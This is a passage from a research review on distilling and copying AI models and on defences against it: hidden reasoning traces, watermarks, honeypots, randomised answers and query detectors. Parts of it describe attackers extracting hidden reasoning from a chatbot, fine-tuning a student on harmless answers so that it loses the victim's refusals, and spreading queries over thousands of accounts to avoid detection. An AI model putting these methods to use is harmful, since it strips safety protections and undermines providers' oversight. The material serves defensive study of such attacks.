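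Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the student never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including some distilled from R1, and found that extra reasoning doesn't yet reliably help on tasks that mainly require knowledge. A small set of reasoning traces is therefore likely to improve a student's mathematics more than its factual recall.

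### When the rules change

A student that does well on new problems may still fail when the rules of a task change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights both by fine-tuning on correct answers and, separately, by reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's own answers and rewarded the correct ones.

One task was a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards, using each once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a 2, a 4, a 6 and a king, the training rule allows 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 = 24. Under the test rule the same pattern gives 27, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 6 + 4. The other task was navigating city streets. The model learned to give compass directions, then was tested on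 using commands such as "left" and "right".

The table shows performance under the changed rules, as the share of games solved or the share of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
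| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on all four, and reinforcement learning made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be just a loss of spatial skill. The model probably kept giving the compass directions it had learned in fine-tuning, even though the new rules didn't allow them. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after some initial fine-tuning, which taught the model to give answers in a consistent format.

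Ye and colleagues present LIMO as a challenge to the view that fine-tuning mostly causes memorisation, but their results are compatible with those of Chu and colleagues because the training data was so different. Chu and colleagues trained their model heavily on a single rule, so it could do well in training without using the rule in the prompt. LIMO's 817 problems covered many areas of mathematics and came with detailed solutions, so a memorised pattern would have been much less useful.

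*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a follow-up on models that handle both images and text, also looks for the cause in the data. It proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program can check. It can make the student more useful without making it a more faithful copy, because the program rewards correct answers whether or not the victim would have given them.

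### How much hidden reasoning adds

Many companies now hide their models' exact reasoning and show users only a summary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how much cyber capability hiding the reasoning keeps from someone copying the model. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces.

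After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After both students had also gone through reinforcement learning, that student led only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets, which makes the finding sound stronger. The reversal may occur because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computing to finish.

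OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning could limit how much cyber capability a copier obtains. The results support this for a copier who stops after fine-tuning or can use the most compute at test time, but not for one who trains the student further and runs it with little compute. The study doesn't measure how much a student gains from copying overall, because both students learned from the same teacher.

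### Whether safeguards carry over

AI companies often warn that a copy will have the victim model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing bioweapons, but gave no measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), saying that copying core capabilities without the matching safety measures may increase misuse. OpenAI makes a similar argument, but its study of reasoning traces compared student models' cyber skills, not their refusals of dangerous requests.

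Some safeguards carried over in the 2023 experiments. As Gudibande and colleagues trained their copies on more ChatGPT conversations, the copies produced less toxic text and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. The conversations came from real users, so they presumably included requests that ChatGPT had refused. However, the researchers measured toxic language and did not test whether the copies would help with something dangerous.

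Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, studied a student model trained only on harmless answers from its victim. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to the victim, a medical language model called Meditron-7B, and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training took 16 hours on one graphics chip, at a cost they put at about $12.

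They then tested the victim, the student and the original Llama model on 50 handwritten harmful requests in ten medical categories, and on 5,000 machine-written ones. LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

| Model | Did not refuse, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 50 requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (victim) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
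| Llama 3, before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Student | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The student refused 3 of the 50 harmful requests, while the victim refused 43. The student's training included no harmful requests, so it had no examples of the victim's refusals to learn from. The student was also less safe than the original Llama model, which had refused 11. Better evidence of this comes from the larger set, where unsafe answers rose by almost 18 points.

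The figures for the victim seem inconsistent, however. If Meditron refused 43 of 50 requests, it gave only 7 substantive answers, yet the classifier marked 33 of its responses as unsafe. At least 26 responses must therefore have counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either the classifier was too strict or many of the refusals contained harmful information. This makes it hard to tell how safe the victim was, and so how much safety the student failed to copy.

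Jahan and Sun's measurements give little support for their description of the student as a faithful copy of the victim's medical abilities. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, the student's answers to harmless questions scored 0.416 against the victim's. The original Llama model's answers scored 0.495, so by this measure training moved the student away from the victim. On a second measure of meaning, similarity to the victim rose only slightly, from 0.320 to 0.348. Even similar wording would not prove medical skill. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun also cite a BERTScore of 0.541 as the student's similarity to the victim, but their table gives that figure for the similarity between the student and the original Llama model.

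The classifier gave the student and the victim the same label on 40 of the 50 requests, but gave the victim and the original Llama model the same label on only 34. This contradicts their claim that the student's safety behaviour was further from both other models than those two were from each other. The student gave 43 unsafe answers and the victim 33, so their labels could match on 40 requests only if the student was unsafe on every request where the victim was. The student may therefore have picked up some of the victim's unsafe behaviour as well as losing its own refusals.

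More training made the student less safe up to a point. The original model gave unsafe answers to 46% of the 50 requests. Training on 1,000 answers from a single dataset raised this to 68%, and the student reached 76% after 5,000 examples and 86% after 10,000. The loss of safety might have little to do with copying Meditron. Jahan and Sun mention earlier studies which found that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safety training. Here the student practised giving a direct answer to every question, and medical answers written by people might have had the same effect. Training a second student on human-written answers would show how much of the loss comes from the victim's answers and how much from fine-tuning itself.

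These experiments suggest that a student can learn refusals if its training data contains them, and can lose those it already had if the data contains none. Whoever makes the copy can choose which refusals to include. Some protections, such as a separate filter that blocks a request before the model responds, can't be copied from answers. The finished product's refusals also depend on any safety training or filters its developer adds after copying.

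## How victims make their answers less useful for copying

A model's owner controls the answers that a copier's student model learns from, though not how the copier trains it. The owner can leave information out of the answers, put errors in them, make them repeat one another, use them to steer the copier towards useless questions, or mark them so that a copy can be recognised later. Honest customers use the same service, so a fair test of a defence measures its effect on them as well as on the student.

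### Leaving information out

The simplest defence is to return hard labels instead of soft ones. This slows copying, but DFMS-HL and similar attacks still work. It also prevents customers from seeing how confident the model is.

Chatbot companies can hide their models' reasoning traces, which are useful for training a student model. OpenAI did this when it released o1-preview in September 2024, showing users only a summary written by a second model. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, and that some users said they received warnings just for using the word "reasoning" in a prompt. The developer Simon Willison objected that he could no longer see how the model had handled a complex prompt.

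Hiding reasoning traces helps only if nobody can get the model to reveal them. In an internal test, OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover the reasoning behind an earlier reply. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news article. The attackers, built on six models, could adapt to the system's responses, which makes this test harder than most in this field.

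OpenAI trained the new model to refuse such requests, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. It also measures how often attackers recover the hidden reasoning, not how much a student model would learn without that reasoning. A copier can still train on the visible answers and summaries.

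According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data harvested by copiers by about 90% to 99%. The article cites anonymous sources who say the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models. If they are right, some of the copying moved to another victim instead of stopping.

### Wrong answers for suspicious queries

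The generators in data-free attacks make images unlike the victim's training data, and an owner can exploit this difference. *MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) detects such images and answers many of them at random.

1. Before offering the service, the owner passes the training images through a vision transformer, which turns each image into a list of features. For each class c, the owner records the average features μ_c and their covariance Σ_c, which describes how the features vary together.
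2. When a query arrives with features f, the system calculates its distance from the nearest class, relative to that class's normal spread: min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c).
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns random scores with probability p and the victim's real answer otherwise. All other queries get the real answer.

With p = 0.7 and a CIFAR-10 victim, the accuracy of DFME's student, which is trained on images chosen to make it disagree with the victim, fell from 88.4% to 22.5%. DisGUIDE instead looks for images on which two students disagree, and the accuracy of its students fell from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels. Random answers should also ruin DFME's gradient estimate, which compares the victim's answers to two almost identical images. If the detector flags both images, both answers are genuine only 9% of the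 time. But false training labels probably cause most of the loss in accuracy, because DisGUIDE trains its generator without querying the victim and its students did almost as badly.

Gurve and colleagues ran both attacks with their published settings, changing only the batch size, and did not adapt them to the defence. The results therefore show how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

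The defence also makes answers less accurate for honest users. The victim's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95.5% to 91.8%, which means nearly twice as many errors. This loss implies that the detector flags roughly 6% of honest images. The exact share of random answers is unclear, because the printed algorithm draws its random number from a bell curve. That would randomise half of the flagged answers even at p = 0, which the text describes as no defence. The draw was presumably meant to be uniform.

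### The same defence with opposite results

An earlier defence, Adaptive Misinformation, also gives misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs. Gurve and colleagues found that it prevented copying more effectively than MisGUIDE but reduced the victim's accuracy to 77.2%. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse with the same attacks and dataset. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. MAD and APGP are defences that alter every answer.

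| Defence | Tested by | Victim, honest queries | DFME student | DisGUIDE student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gurve and colleagues | 95.5% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Gurve and colleagues | 77.2% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| MisGUIDE | Gurve and colleagues | 91.8% | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| None | Yang and colleagues | 95.54% | 88.10% | 94.02% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Yang and colleagues | 94.62% | 82.02% | 88.19% |
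| MAD | Yang and colleagues | 95.16% | 70.53% | 69.57% |
| APGP | Yang and colleagues | 95.54% | 52.27% | 61.13% |
| Model-Guardian | Yang and colleagues | 95.54% | 11.81% | 14.93% |

The two teams probably set the detection threshold differently. With a stricter threshold, the defence gives misleading answers to more copiers but also to more honest users, so a student's accuracy under a defence means little without the accuracy honest users get at the same threshold.

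Model-Guardian appears to avoid this trade-off. The owner trains three detectors on generated images from different sources. If any detector flags a query, the system adds the same number to every probability in its answer and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, adding 1 turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.425, 0.3, 0.275). The order stays the same, so a wrongly flagged customer still gets the model's top class.

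Another rule may matter more than the altered probabilities. It ends a user's service after 50,000 queries if more than half were suspicious, which would stop an attack planned for 20 million queries after 0.25% of them. DFME students score little better than guessing after a few thousand queries, so the cut-off alone could explain much of the result.

In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge accounts instead of single queries. Their detector keeps the features of an account's latest queries and compares them class by class with the training data. If the difference is too large, the victim returns random labels. They set the threshold to let 95% of honest queries through. With a window of 16 queries, the detector missed only 0.03% of CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 victim. A detector based on the victim's confidence in each image missed 34.46%.

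Those honest queries were CIFAR-10 test images, which real customers' queries seldom resemble closely. When the honest users sent pictures of the same kinds of object from a different collection, the misses rose to 5.69% for the account-based detector and 57.80% for the confidence-based one. At this threshold, an honest user would still get a random label for one query in twenty. A looser threshold would reduce that but miss more of the copier's queries.

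### Changing every answer

An owner who can't identify copiers can alter everyone's answers slightly. MAD changes the probabilities so that training on them moves the student's weights in a wrong direction. In the table, it lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.38 points and the DFME student's by 17.6. Mei and colleagues argue that such defences can change answers only slightly if the service is to stay useful, and that they offer almost no protection against attacks that use only hard labels.

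Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to text. The owner wants answers that remain useful to read but make a student worse at some task, such as mathematics. The owner can't see the student, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ its loss on the task. Training on a token t moves θ in the direction of ∇ln P_θ(t), where P_θ(t) is the probability that the proxy gives to t. This changes the loss approximately in proportion to

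Δ(t) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ln P_θ(t) ≈ [ln P_θ′(t) − ln P_θ(t)] / ε, with θ′ = θ + ε∇ℓ(θ).

If Δ(t) is positive, learning to write t makes the proxy worse at the task. The owner can estimate Δ for all tokens at once by running the proxy twice, with its normal weights and with weights moved slightly in the direction that raises ℓ. The victim then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp( ln V(t)/τ + λΔ(t) ),

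where V(t) is its normal probability for t, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence.

Suppose the victim samples from two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. At τ = 1, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the victim now usually outputs the token that was originally less likely, which lowers the quality of its answers. With λ = 0 the answers are normal, and a larger λ makes them worse for both student models and readers.

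### Answers that repeat across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS) is meant to harm the student model without making any customer's answers worse. It targets copiers who spread their queries over many accounts. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens and normally draws new ones for each answer. LADS instead calculates them from a secret key, the topic of the question and the number of questions the account has already asked on that topic. For example, the third question about quadratic equations gets the same random numbers on every account.

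Within one account the numbers never repeat, so each answer has the same probabilities as before and is independent of the others. Across accounts, similar questions tend to get similar answers, so a copier who combines the accounts' answers has less varied training data. In the simplest version, which ignores topics, K accounts with T queries each provide only T different answers instead of KT. The bound on the student's generalisation error then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be if all the answers were independent.

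The language experiments used a model with 397 billion weights as the victim and ten wordings of each question. A Llama student's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 43.59% to 73.39% when it trained on ordinary answers, but only to 62.72% when it trained on LADS answers. Across five combinations of student and test, the defence removed between 19% and 44% of the student's gain, so the students still kept most of it. The theory for questions with topics doesn't explain these results well. It predicts a clear benefit only if the copier has many more accounts than topics, and the experiments had at least 7,500 topics.

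For image generators, the effect depended on how much randomness the accounts shared. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. The student's FID rose from 8.50 to 29.8 with full sharing and perfect grouping of queries, but only to 9.20 when sharing and grouping were both at 70%.

The "lossless" guarantee covers only what a single account receives, so two colleagues who each ask the same question for the first time could get identical answers. Researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety than it can produce, so the paper recommends giving them separate access. The guarantee also means LADS can't hinder a copier who needs only a few queries from one account.

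### A honeypot for curious copiers

In some attacks, the copier chooses each new question from the topics mentioned in the last answer. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence, Knowledge Trap, that uses this pattern to waste the copier's query budget. For each field, the defender prepares 1,500 entries of true but useless information, such as obsolete medical theories, and links each entry to three others. When a user's questions look suspicious, the system answers normally but adds a sentence that mentions one of these topics. If the copier asks about that topic, the reply leads to more of the prepared entries.

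The suspicion score rises with long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of questions in a session. The score measures that number as a share of the copier's total budget, which a real provider wouldn't know.

With GPT-4.1 as the victim and 500 queries, the defence reduced the student's average agreement on five medical, financial and legal tests from 44.0% to 37.8%. In a medical run with 200 queries, it sent about 90% of the questions asked after detection to the honeypot. The drop in agreement is surprisingly small for a defence that wastes so many queries. The student was already a capable chatbot, so much of its agreement with GPT-4.1 probably didn't come from the queries.

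Dai and Dong also tested copiers who knew about the defence. On medical questions, the normal reduction was 8.2 points. Against these copiers, it ranged from 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4) to 15.8. The effect was close to zero for copiers with a fixed list of questions.

The detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. For simulated heavy users, the score stayed below 0.57 in 95% of cases, close to the threshold of 0.6. A false alarm would do little harm, though, because the customer would still get the normal answer with one irrelevant sentence added.

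### Marking answers

A watermark is meant to leave a statistical trace in the student that the victim model's owner can later use as evidence of copying, not to make the student worse. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine a favoured quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the system adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. This would raise a combined probability of 25% to about 71%. A student trained on enough of this text should also use favoured tokens more often than chance.

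The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of mark on students trained with 1,000 queries and found no reliable trace of any of them. One method, Antidistillation Fingerprinting, gave no evidence for two of the three attacks. Another, Radioactivity, produced a false alarm. For the QEDKS attack, its test gave a p-value of about 0.00000003, apparently strong evidence, for a student trained on marked answers, but almost the same value for one trained on unmarked answers. An owner relying on this test could accuse a developer who had never trained a model on marked answers.

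Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the marks in two ways. Both made the student less like the victim. It is hard to say whether either removed anything, because the marks had left so little trace.

DuFFin, another method in the benchmark, checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers as the victim to 508 multiple-choice questions, without marking the victim's answers. The model that agreed with the victim most often, at 70.5%, was an independent control made by the same company. The three copies agreed on 25.2% to 46.7% of questions. The copy agreed more often than the control in only two of the 12 possible pairs of a copy and a control.

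### Which defences hold across attacks

None of the ten defences in the benchmark worked reliably against all the attacks it faced. Three of them try to make answers less useful for training: antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which adjusts the victim's output layer; and Trace Rewriting, in which a model rewrites each answer before the user receives it. The table shows the student's average accuracy on six tests after 1,000 queries.

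| Attack | Ordinary answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling had the only large effect, lowering QEDKS by 3.5 points. Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy in all three cases, but by less than a point. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much worse the altered answers were for readers, so the benchmark can't show whether even the 3.5-point drop justified the loss in quality.

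These results may underestimate the defences, because some of the students had copied very little. The SeqKD student agreed with the victim on 25.2% of DuFFin's questions, compared with 27.8% for the same model before training. Such a student has gained nothing for a defence to take away, and has changed too little to carry a mark. A test with far more queries would be more informative.

The results were clearest for the query detectors. Two of the three, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which come from templates and follow-up questions. On SeqKD batches, whose questions come from a fixed pool, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged 5%. The third detector, PRADA, flagged none of the QEDKS batches, 5% of the SeqKD batches and one of the four honest batches. MMD and SEAT flagged none of the honest batches, but four batches are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A detector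 that wrongly flagged 30% of honest batches would still flag none of the four about a quarter of the time.

### When copying looks like ordinary use

The detectors had little chance of flagging queries from the fixed pool, because 80% of them are questions that real people had asked chatbots. Copiers differ from customers in what they do with the answers, which the owner can't see. Detection is even harder when a copier sends few queries, and some attacks on language models use fewer than 100.

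A large campaign can also involve few requests per account. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning during two days in July, or about four each. The same article says that Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, with fewer than six requests per account per day. The companies still found these campaigns, which suggests that the content of requests and links between accounts are more revealing than volume. Those signs would not expose a lone copier who asks ordinary questions.

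If copiers are rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches every copier but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag about ten honest customers for each copier. Random answers could endanger those customers if the model classifies medical images, while an irrelevant sentence would only be a nuisance. Owners who can't avoid such mistakes have good reason to choose the milder response, but in these experiments the honeypot lowered agreement by only about 6 points, while MisGUIDE's random answers lowered accuracy by 60 to 70 points.
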